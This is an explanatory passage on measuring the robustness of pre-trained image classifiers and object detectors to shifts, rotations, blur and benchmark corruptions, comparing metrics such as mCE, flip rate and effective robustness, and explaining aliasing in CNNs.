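# How Pre-trained Image Classifiers and Object Detectors Respond to Input Transformations, and How to Compare Them Fairly

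## What are input transformations, and which models are being compared?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat". An object detector takes a photograph and returns a set of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score. Nearly all current classifiers and detectors are neural networks, and most users download one that is already trained. An input transformation is a controlled change to the photograph before the network processes it. Researchers apply these changes because cameras tilt, shake, fog up and work in poor light, and a network that scores well on clean test photographs can give different output under these conditions.

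A photograph of a dog on a lawn still shows a dog if we shift it ten pixels to the right, rotate it by 15 degrees, halve its brightness or blur it slightly, so a classifier should return "dog" in all four cases. A detector also returns a box around the dog, and the correct box depends on the transformation. The box should stay in place when we darken or blur the image, and move ten pixels to the right when we shift it. When we rotate the image, the box needs new corners, which we can't compute from the old box alone.

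### How the correct answer changes

Write a transformation as T(x; s), where x is the image and s is the setting: an angle, a number of pixels, a blur width. Some transformations need several numbers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, write a rotation followed by a shift as T(x; δu, δv, θ). A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

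u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The new positions seldom fall on whole pixels, so the software interpolates between neighbouring pixels, which softens the image slightly. Rotation also leaves empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black, and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a network with black corners and tested it with mirrored ones, or the reverse. The test image therefore depends on the interpolation method and the corner fill as well as the angle.

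A classifier f is invariant to the transformation if f(T(x; s)) = f(x) for every image, a definition that *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) gives in nearly the same symbols. Detectors need the more general property of equivariance. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) defines this as the existence of a map M, the same for every image, that turns the old output into the new one: f(T(x; s)) = M(f(x)). For the shifted dog, M adds ten pixels to the horizontal coordinates of each box and leaves the labels alone. Invariance is the special case in which M does nothing. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (Manfredi and Wang, 2020) bases its detector test on this distinction, since a detector whose boxes did not move with the image would be wrong. Neither property guarantees a correct answer, since a classifier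 that returns "cat" for the dog and all four copies is still invariant.

Detection boxes are hard to update correctly when an image is rotated. A detection box is the tightest upright rectangle around an object, and, as Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, many shapes share the same box. For example, a ball 100 pixels across has the same box as a square tile with 100-pixel sides. After the image is rotated by 45 degrees, the ball's box should still be 100 pixels wide, but the tile's should be 141. The usual method rotates the old box and draws an upright rectangle around the result. This gives the correct box for the tile, but a box with twice the correct area for the ball. A perfect prediction for the ball would then have an intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) of only 0.5 with its label, the lowest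 overlap that one common detection score accepts.

Kalra and colleagues were concerned with training labels, but the same mistake in test labels would penalise a detector for predicting the correct box. Their replacement treats every object as an ellipse. It is still an estimate, with an average overlap of about 73% with the boxes of randomly generated shapes. Rotating an outline of the object and then drawing a box around it avoids the need to estimate. COCO, the standard detection dataset, supplies an outline for every labelled object. Some detectors output tilted boxes instead, including the YOLOv11-OBB model that *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) suggests for measuring bottles that float at an angle. Predicting tilted boxes is a different task, because it requires tilted labels.

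### Families of transformation

| Family | Examples | Setting | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | shift, rotation, rescaling | pixels, degrees, scale factor | move with the image |
| Photometric | brightness, contrast, colour | multiplier or offset | stay the same |
| Noise and blur | sensor noise, poor focus, camera motion | noise level, blur width | stay the same |
| Compression | JPEG | quality level | stay the same |
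| Simulated weather | fog, snow, frost | density and a random pattern | stay the same |
| Occlusion | a blank patch over part of the image | patch size and position | stay the same unless the patch hides the object |

The classifier's label stays the same in every row, up to a point. Thick enough fog leaves nothing to label.

Most published tests draw on the image corruptions introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 corruptions at five numbered severities to the validation photographs of the ImageNet classification dataset. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather and "digital", but the groups are loose. Brightness counts as weather, so a good average on weather may partly reflect an easy brightness test, and contrast is grouped with JPEG compression under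 digital. Kalra and colleagues use a different grouping, which classes Gaussian blur and the removal of patches as photometric.

ImageNet-C includes almost no geometric transformations apart from elastic stretching of small regions. Its companion set, ImageNet-P, covers shifts, rotations, tilts and rescaling in sequences of more than 30 frames. In the shift sequence, the image moves one pixel per frame. For object detection, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) introduced corrupted versions of COCO, Pascal and Cityscapes.

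Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise is also slightly compressed. They also generated a new random fog pattern for each image, so the setting s has to include that pattern if two models are to receive identical pictures.

### Who picks the setting

A tester can fix a transformation's setting in advance, draw it at random from a range, or search the range for a setting that makes the model fail. This choice can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of model does. Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels. Its accuracy was 75.96% on untransformed ImageNet photographs and 63.39% with one random rotation and shift per image. When they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts,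 and counted an image as a failure if any combination produced a wrong label, accuracy fell to 31.42%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich make the same distinction in general terms, defining corruption robustness as average performance over the changes a camera might meet and adversarial robustness as the minimum over changes tailored to the model. The minimum found also depends on how good the search is. When Engstrom and colleagues followed the gradient of the network's error instead of using a grid, accuracy was 63.12%, barely below the result for a single random draw, whereas the worst of ten random tries gave 47.83%. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports a similar result for camera roll of the kind that turbulence causes in an aircraft, with limits from ±2 to ±30 degrees. The gradient method again did no better than random tries, and a method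 that searches the whole range found worse failures at every limit.

Other test sets use naturally different images instead of transforming existing ones. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set, collected about a decade after the original by the same protocol. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet categories. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, notes that classifiers can struggle even with new photographs collected by the same procedure. Such images have no setting s and no untransformed version, so a model's outputs can't be compared before and after the change.

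### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3, that gives a high value wherever the pixels beneath it match some pattern. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so that responses to edges combine into responses to textures and parts. To save computation, most CNNs also reduce the number of positions in later layers, either by moving the filter two or more pixels at a time (a stride of two or more) or by keeping one value per small neighbourhood (pooling). Many finish by averaging over all remaining positions.

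Shifting a dog within an image can change the average of a filter's responses, even though the network uses the same filter everywhere. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, attribute this to strides, which make the network skip positions. Suppose a filter responds only when the dog's nose is at its centre. With a stride of two, the network applies that filter only at even-numbered pixels. If a one-pixel shift moves the nose from an even-numbered pixel to an odd one, the filter is never centred on it and the response disappears. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the CNNs they tested, the strides multiply to 60, so they expect exact invariance for only one shift in 60², or 3,600.

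A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers. As Mondal and Jagtap (2026) describe in their review *In Transformer We Trust?*, the network combines these numbers with positional embeddings, which encode where each patch was in the image, and passes them through layers of self-attention, which update each patch's numbers using a weighted mixture of the numbers from all the patches. Without the positional embeddings, the network would treat the image as an unordered set of patches. Dividing the image into patches also makes shifts harder to handle. Shifting the image by 16 pixels moves whole patches to new positions, but shifting it by five pixels changes the contents of nearly every patch.

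Later designs combined features of CNNs and transformers. Swin is a transformer that limits attention to local windows and gradually merges patches, much as a CNN reduces the resolution of its feature maps. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a CNN based on a ResNet, with features taken from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the image into small patches, larger 7 by 7 filters, and a longer training schedule with heavier augmentation. As a result, "CNN" can mean quite different networks in comparisons from 2018 and 2023.

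### Backbones, checkpoints and detectors

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build a vision system. A backbone turns the image into features, and a head turns the features into the task's output. Developers first train the backbone on a large general dataset (pre-training) and then adapt it, with a new head, to a specific task. Pre-training may use human labels, no labels, or captions, as in CLIP, which learns to match images with text. A checkpoint is the set of weights that a pre-training run produces and that people download.

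Detector heads can be one-stage, two-stage or transformer-based. One-stage detectors predict boxes and labels across the whole image in a single pass. RetinaNet does this by adjusting a grid of preset boxes, and CenterNet by finding peaks in a map of likely object centres. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies and refines each one. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN produce many overlapping boxes for one object, so they need non-maximum suppression to remove the duplicates. Transformer-based detectors, which began with DETR in 2020, use a fixed number of learned queries. Each query gathers information from the image features and produces one box or "no object". Training assigns one query to each object, so the original design doesn't need non-maximum suppression. "Transformer-based" here describes only the head, since the first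 DETR had a ResNet backbone and a Faster R-CNN can have a Swin Transformer backbone.

### ImageNet and COCO

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. The full ImageNet dataset has over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of visual benchmarks. Classifier tests nearly always use the 1,000-category subset from the annual contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) puts that subset at about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per category).

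COCO has 80 object categories. Voxel51's *coco 2017* page lists 118,287 training images, 5,000 validation images and 40,670 test images. The test labels are not public, according to the documentation from Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO detectors, so detector comparisons mostly use the validation images. These contain about 36,000 object outlines, roughly seven per image, though *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) reports 410 pairs of near-duplicate outlines.

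The first release, in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), had 82,783 training and 40,504 validation images. The 2017 version used the same images but moved 35,504 of them from the validation set to the training set. A detector trained on the 2017 version was therefore trained on most of the 2014 validation images.

### Why downloaded models are hard to compare

It is easy to measure whether a downloaded CNN or transformer loses less accuracy on 50,000 blurred photographs, but harder to explain why. Goldblum and colleagues name architecture, pre-training method and pre-training data as the three main influences on a pre-trained model. Developers also spend different amounts of effort on tuning, and Goldblum and colleagues call a precise like-for-like comparison of public checkpoints "infeasible". They still compared public checkpoints because those are what practitioners can get. Their comparison is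 a fair way to choose which checkpoint to download.

Comparing pre-trained checkpoints gives only weak evidence of which architecture is steadier, because two checkpoints of the same architecture can differ more than checkpoints of different architectures. Azulay and Weiss shifted a crop of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the top label changed. It changed on 6.1% of images for the ResNet-50 checkpoint from the PyTorch software library and on 14% for the one from Keras. The three architectures they took from PyTorch ranged only from 6.1% to 6.8%.

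The training recipe is an obvious possible cause in such cases. Modas warns that training with random rotations of up to 10 degrees might not protect a classifier against larger ones, so a checkpoint's weaknesses may reflect its developers' choice of augmentation. Differences in model size and training data can also mislead. Mondal and Jagtap write that early claims for the robustness of vision transformers often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs.

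Detectors can differ in more ways than classifiers. Of the three that Manfredi and Wang tested, CenterNet's score varied most under one-pixel shifts. It also had a deeper backbone than the other two, a different way of removing duplicate boxes, and the only training recipe with extensive augmentation. Manfredi and Wang suspect the duplicate removal caused the variation, but their comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the backbone and augmentation.

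The same setting can produce a different transformation for each model because models take images at different resolutions. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, the ImageNet tests of Engstrom and colleagues used 299, and Ultralytics uses 640 in its training example for the YOLO26 detector. A 24-pixel shift is 11% of the width at 224, 8% at 299 and under 4% at 640. Two downloaded checkpoints commonly differ in architecture, training data, training recipe, model size and input resolution all at once, so any of these could cause a gap between them under blur or rotation.

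## How is robustness to a transformation measured?

Common measures of robustness can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A classifies 80% of clean photographs correctly and 60% of the same photographs after blurring, while model B scores 70% and 55%. Model A is more accurate on the blurred photographs, but its accuracy drops by 20 percentage points and model B's by only 15.

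### Accuracy, drop and retention

Write a₀ for accuracy on the clean images and a₁ for accuracy on the transformed ones. The three simplest measures are

transformed accuracy = a₁
absolute drop = a₀ − a₁
retention = a₁ / a₀

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed accuracy | 60% | 55% | A |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 15 points | B |
| Retention | 0.75 | 0.79 | B |

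Transformed accuracy is the share of correct answers a user would get on blurred photographs. It depends on both general accuracy and sensitivity to blur, because a better classifier usually scores higher on blurred photographs even if blur harms it just as much. Drop and retention partly correct for this, but they tend to favour weak models, which have less accuracy to lose. They can also rank models differently. A model that scored 50% on the original photographs and 37% on the blurred ones would have a drop of 13 points, smaller than that of A or B, but a retention of 0.74, the lowest of the three.

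*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) compares a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% when the images change with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. It calls the first model more robust, although the second is still slightly more accurate on the changed images. The second model is therefore the better choice for someone who only needs correct labels for those images.

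### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruption types at five severities, which gives 75 versions of each photograph and 3.75 million images in total. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four further types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation) for tuning models, so that a model has not seen the 15 test types before it is tested. They discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it. They allow ordinary cropping and mirroring, as well as training with other distortions such as uniform noise.

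Their summary score, the mean corruption error (mCE), compares each model with AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate for corruption type c at severity s, the corruption error for that type is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a network worse than AlexNet can score above 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in the 2019 tests, which means that its error rates were on average 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the images.

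*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) explains that dividing by AlexNet's error puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors. Averaged over severities, AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of the images with changed brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels the wrong colour. One extra percentage point of error on brightness therefore raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise.

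Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference network will do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average of error rates. Any fixed reference does give a usable scale, but the choice can change which model wins. Consider two invented models and a benchmark with only these two corruption types:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Error on brightness | 30% | 36% |
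| Error on impulse noise | 70% | 62% |
| Plain average error | 50% | 49% |
| Average after dividing by AlexNet's errors | 64.5% | 65.4% |

Model D makes fewer errors overall, but model C has the better mCE because mCE weights the corruptions using AlexNet's error rates. Nothing about blur, noise or photography justifies those weights. *NoisyMix* (2022) instead reports plain average accuracy on ImageNet-C and a second average that excludes the noise types. The second average is useful when a model's training may have included noise.

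The mCE has the same weakness as transformed accuracy, since a network can improve its score just by making fewer errors on all images, clean ones included. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded in 2019 that the gains from AlexNet to ResNet were mostly in accuracy, with little change in robustness itself. Clean accuracy doesn't explain every difference, since DenseNet-121, another CNN, had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

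Subtracting the clean error makes the weights more uneven. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, and brightness raises it by 13 points while impulse noise raises it by 48.8. A point of extra error on brightness therefore counts nearly four times as much as a point on impulse noise. A single corruption type can then distort the average. SqueezeNet, a small CNN, has a relative mCE of 117.9, but it scores 229 on JPEG compression and averages about 110 on the other 14 types.

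### What an average hides

Two networks with different weaknesses can have similar averages. In the 2019 results, ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than the older VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9), but about half of the gap comes from pixelation and JPEG compression, and VGG-19 does slightly better on fog (75 against 78). VGG-19 scores 102 on pixelation, which is worse than AlexNet, although its clean error is 16 points lower. Scores for individual corruptions are therefore more useful than the average when choosing a model for foggy roads or heavily compressed web images.

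Averaging over severities also hides differences between networks. A network with error rates of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% at the five severities has the same average as one with 35, 38, 40, 42 and 45%. The first is better for a camera used only in light haze, and the second for one used in thick fog.

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) plot accuracy against severity because results can depend on the severity tested. They cite two earlier comparisons under adversarial attack, one that found transformers more robust than CNNs and one that found no advantage. They attribute the conflict to different noise limits. For 55 ImageNet models, they report both the curves and the mean corruption error (mCE). If two models' curves cross, a claim that one is more robust needs to state the range of severities it covers.

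### Consistency and ImageNet-P

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs before and after a small rotation:

| | Right after rotation | Wrong after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 75 | 5 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so the drop is zero and retention is 1, even though correctness changed on 10 of the 100 photographs. The absolute drop is the share of images that turn wrong minus the share that turn right. Model A's 20-point drop could therefore mean that 20% of images turned wrong and none turned right, or that 30% turned wrong and 10% turned right.

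Consistency counts changed answers directly. For N images,

consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(T(xᵢ; s)) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In the rotation example consistency is at most 90%, and it is lower if some of the 15 photographs that stay wrong move from one wrong label to another.

The consistency formula doesn't use the correct label, so a model that always answers "dog" is perfectly consistent, even though it would be right only 0.1% of the time on a test with 1,000 equally common categories. Its drop would be zero and its retention would be 1, so all three measures can mislead when reported without clean accuracy.

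ImageNet-P applies this idea to its image sequences. Besides shifts, rotations, tilts and rescaling, these cover two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow and brightness. In most sequences each frame slightly alters the frame before it. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different top labels. For m sequences of n frames, with x(i, j) as frame j of sequence i,

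FP = 1/[m(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j − 1))], with j running from 2 to n

Noise frames have no natural order, so the noise formula compares each one with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame. A model's flip rate is its flip probability (FP) divided by AlexNet's, and its mean flip rate is the average over the ten types of change. In the rescaling sequences, ResNet-18's top label changed between 15.6% of neighbouring frame pairs, compared with 23.53% for AlexNet.

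The weights here also come from AlexNet's results. Its prediction flipped on 4.89% of brightness steps and 30.06% of shot-noise comparisons, so an extra flip under brightness counts about six times as much as one under shot noise. Comparing neighbouring frames also means that a lasting mistake can add very little to the flip probability. If a classifier switches from "dog" to "cat" at the second of 31 frames and never switches back, it has flipped once in 30 steps, or 3.3%. A classifier that alternates between two similar dog breeds at every frame has a flip probability of 100%, though many users would find its answers more useful.

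The choice of stability measure can change the conclusion about a design. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured both how often the top label changes (the mean flip rate) and how much the ordered list of the five most likely labels changes. Lower scores are better on both measures. They found that adding batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features, to VGG-19 made its top label slightly more stable (the score fell from 66.9 to 65.1) but its five-label list less stable (the score rose from 78.6 to 80.5).

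### The worst case over a range

The measures so far use settings that the tester has fixed or drawn at random. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier gives the right label yᵢ at every setting in a range S:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over s in S of 1[f(T(xᵢ; s)) = yᵢ]

Worst-case accuracy takes the minimum over angles for each image separately, so it can be lower than the accuracy at the worst angle. If a classifier fails on a different 10% of images at each of five angles, its accuracy is 90% at each angle, but it classifies only 50% of the images correctly at all five.

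Testers usually estimate the minimum by trying a finite number of settings. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) describes worst-of-k, which draws k random settings and keeps the worst result, as a compromise between one random draw and a full grid. An image that fails at 5% of settings has a 95% chance of passing one draw and about a 60% chance of passing ten. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same range of settings and searched it equally thoroughly.

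Making an already dense grid finer may change the measured accuracy very little. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that accuracy was only slightly lower with a grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts than with a coarser one.

Worst-case accuracy treats an image that the network misclassifies at one of 775 settings the same as an image it misclassifies at all of them. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the number of settings at which each image was misclassified, which shows this difference. In their tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, about 10% of the digits that the network had classified correctly were misclassified at a fifth of the settings.

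Worst-case measures are still used in 2026. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* reports a survival rate at each limit on camera roll instead of a single score, then repeats the test with rotation and contrast changing together. Survival under a complete search cannot rise as the limit widens, so the useful information is how quickly it falls.

### Effective robustness

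Each simple measure makes an assumption about how much transformed accuracy should rise with clean accuracy. Ranking models by drop assumes that each extra point of clean accuracy should bring one extra point of transformed accuracy. Ranking by transformed accuracy makes no allowance for clean accuracy at all. Taori and colleagues estimate the relation from data and measure each model's distance from it:

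ρ(f) = a₁(f) − β(a₀(f))

Here β is a baseline that predicts accuracy on transformed images from accuracy on clean images, and ρ is the effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models but fitted β only to the 78 trained on standard ImageNet data without any attempt to make them robust.

Assume for models A and B that the baseline is β(x) = 1.2x − 35, in percentage points. It predicts 61% for A, which scored 60%, so ρ is −1. It predicts 49% for B, which scored 55%, so ρ is +6 and B is more robust. With a flatter baseline, β(x) = 0.3x + 36, the predictions are 60% and 57%. A then has ρ = 0 and B has −2, so A is ahead. For any straight baseline with slope m,

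ρ(A) − ρ(B) = 5 − 10m

so B wins whenever the slope is above 0.5, and the height of the line makes no difference.

Measured slopes for corruptions are well above 0.5. In the results of Taori and colleagues, ResNet-18 beats AlexNet by 13.2 points on clean images and 13.5 on corrupted ones, averaged over corruptions, which is a slope of about 1.0. ResNet-152 beats ResNet-18 by 8.6 points on clean images and 12.8 on corrupted ones, a slope of about 1.5. Model B would therefore win if blur followed the same pattern.

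The slope changes because accuracy can't follow one straight line from 0 to 100%. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the line after converting each accuracy α to its logit, log[α/(1 − α)], which stretches the scale near both ends. The probit, another common choice, does the same using the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared the fits for ImageNet models tested on a second set of photographs. R², the share of variation the line explains, was 0.984 on the plain scale, 0.995 with probits and 0.996 with logits.

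This close fit may be partly luck. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two straight segments on the plain scale fit ImageNet models almost exactly as well as one line on the probit scale. A single line on the plain scale missed at least one model by 4.4 points. That is more than twice the highest effective robustness (2.1 points) that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2 among models more accurate than ResNet-50.

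For some transformations, no line fits well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested models on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a ten-category dataset of small images. On the probit scale, R² was 0.99 for fog but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise. When the fit is this poor, ordinary models lie far above and below the line, so a large ρ is weak evidence that a model has any special property.

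Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified problem in which two classes form round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. The transformation multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their width by γ and moves them in a random direction. The probits of linear classifiers' clean and transformed accuracies then lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and closer as the number of dimensions grows.

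Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar values, so the distribution of images is stretched in some directions. Adding independent noise to each pixel changes the shape of this distribution, and in the simplified problem this breaks the linear trend between accuracy on clean and noisy images. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They also found that every corruption gave a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but did not establish why.

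*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found another exception. In datasets where an irrelevant feature correlates with the label, the relation stayed curved even on the probit scale.

The baseline also depends on which models the tester includes. The 78 models tested by Taori and colleagues range from AlexNet to EfficientNet and predate vision transformers, so a transformer's distance from their line shows how it differs from a trend among CNNs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) measures CLIP against models trained on ImageNet. CLIP differs from those models in both training data and method, so its height above the line doesn't show how much each contributes. Pre-training on other data moved models off the line in only some of the tests by Miller and colleagues.

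A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues report results for a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to fool the network. It scored 62.4% on clean images and 32.4% on corrupted ones. ShuffleNet, an ordinary small network with a similar clean score, scored 23.6% on corrupted images, so the adversarially trained network is well above the trend. But an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 41.6% on the corrupted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the modified model's accuracy on transformed images minus the original model's. Here it is −9.2 points.

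High effective robustness can also come from training on the test corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained on four ImageNet-C corruptions reached ρ = 13.3 points on that benchmark, compared with 14.2 for the best model trained with general-purpose augmentation.

### Measures for detectors

Detector benchmarks replace accuracy with mAP. Michaelis and colleagues average it over the 15 corruption types and five severities to get mean performance under corruption (mPC), and divide by the clean score to get relative performance under corruption (rPC), which is the same as retention:

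mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)
rPC = mPC / P_clean

P is the dataset's usual score. Neither formula uses a reference network, so every corruption type has equal weight. Michaelis and colleagues rank models by mPC and ask for the clean score and rPC to be reported alongside it. The two measures can disagree for detectors, as they do for classifiers. On COCO, Cascade R-CNN has a higher mPC than Faster R-CNN with the same backbone (20.1 against 18.2) but a slightly lower rPC (49.7% against 50.2%).

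Values of rPC from different datasets aren't directly comparable. The Pascal score uses a single overlap threshold of 0.5, whereas the COCO score averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A corruption that makes boxes slightly less precise can therefore lower the COCO score without changing the Pascal score.

Consistency is also harder to define for detectors. Computing mAP involves ranking boxes from the whole test set by confidence, so an image isn't simply right or wrong. To count changed answers, a tester must first decide which boxes match. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, the documentation for a widely used detection library, lists the clean score, corrupted score and their ratio for 12 detectors. It notes that results vary slightly because the software applies the corruptions at random.

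### Choosing a measure

The relevant measure for choosing a model to deploy is transformed accuracy, weighted by how often each condition will occur. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by real-world frequencies, although the mCE doesn't use these weights. If a share q of a camera's photographs are blurred, model A will be right on 80 − 20q per cent of them and model B on 70 − 15q. Model A is at least five points ahead whatever the share, so B's smaller drop is no reason to choose it. Where a single failure could have serious consequences, worst-case accuracy over the expected range of conditions also matters.

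To isolate sensitivity, researchers can count the images that go from correct to incorrect under the transformation and those that go from incorrect to correct, and report both counts with consistency and clean accuracy. To compare two models, they can also take only the images that both classify correctly when clean and count how many each misclassifies after the transformation. This removes the advantage of the model with higher clean accuracy, but it leaves out the harder images.

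Measuring how a design choice affects robustness requires two models that differ only in that choice. Relative robustness is the difference in their accuracy on transformed inputs, and effective robustness indicates how much of that difference exceeds what their difference in clean accuracy predicts.

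## How do pre-trained classifiers respond to shifts, rotations and rescaling?

Shifting a photograph by a few pixels barely changes a pre-trained classifier's average accuracy, but it changes the predicted label for a noticeable share of photographs. Large rotations and strong rescaling also lower average accuracy. Most of the research concerns shifts, because convolution seems to guarantee that they won't affect a CNN's predictions.

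### Subsampling and aliasing

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so moving the image one pixel to the right moves the filter's responses one pixel to the right. Averaging the responses over all positions then gives the same result as before the move, because the responses are the same numbers in a different order. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (Sundaramoorthi and Wang, 2019) proves that any CNN built this way is exactly shift-invariant if it never subsamples and the image is surrounded by blank space.

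Nearly all CNNs do subsample. Suppose that a filter's responses along one row of an image are 0 0 2 6 2 0 0 0, and that the next layer keeps only every second value, starting with the first:

| Shift | All responses | Values kept | Average of kept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 2 6 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 0 | 1.0 |
| One step | 0 0 0 2 6 2 0 0 | 0 0 6 0 | 1.5 |
| Two steps | 0 0 0 0 2 6 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 | 1.0 |

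The average of all eight responses is 1.25 in every row. After subsampling, a one-step shift raises the average from 1.0 to 1.5 and the largest value from 2 to 6. A two-step shift only moves the kept values along by one place, so the average stays at 1.0.

This error, called aliasing, occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a signal's fastest variation, which needs at least two samples per cycle. The peak in the example is too narrow for samples two steps apart.

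The standard remedy is to blur the responses before subsampling. If blurring replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the layer keeps 0, 2.5, 2.5, 0 before the one-step shift and 0, 0.5, 4, 0.5 after it. Both sets now average 1.25, but the individual values still differ. This matters because CNNs apply a nonlinear function between layers, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. If the next layer subtracts 3 and then applies that function, it outputs four zeros for the unshifted signal and 0, 0, 1, 0 for the shifted one. According to Sundaramoorthi and Wang, Azulay and Weiss had already said that nonlinearities prevent blurring from giving full invariance.

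Removing subsampling altogether would solve the problem at a high price. The later filters would have to be much larger to cover the same part of the image, and the full-size feature maps would take up far more memory during training. Sundaramoorthi and Wang instead build filters from smooth bell curves and their derivatives. For a network F and a shift of s pixels, they prove that

|F(shifted image) − F(image)| ≤ C|s|

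for some constant C, even with subsampling. A small shift can therefore change the features only slightly, although a slight change is enough to alter the label of a photograph that the classifier finds ambiguous.

### Padding and final layers

A CNN can also learn where an object is. A 3 by 3 filter centred on a corner pixel extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. The filter's responses near the border therefore differ from those in the middle, and later layers can use this difference to encode position.

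Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of an image. A network with a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by the maximum over all positions, learned to tell the two cases apart perfectly, whereas a truly shift-invariant network could only have guessed.

The effect reaches well beyond the border because each layer passes border information further inwards. When Kayhan and van Gemert added increasingly wide black margins around their images, a ResNet-18 could still identify the corner even with margins 128 pixels wide. A normal ImageNet input is 224 pixels wide, so no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, and position information can reach the whole image.

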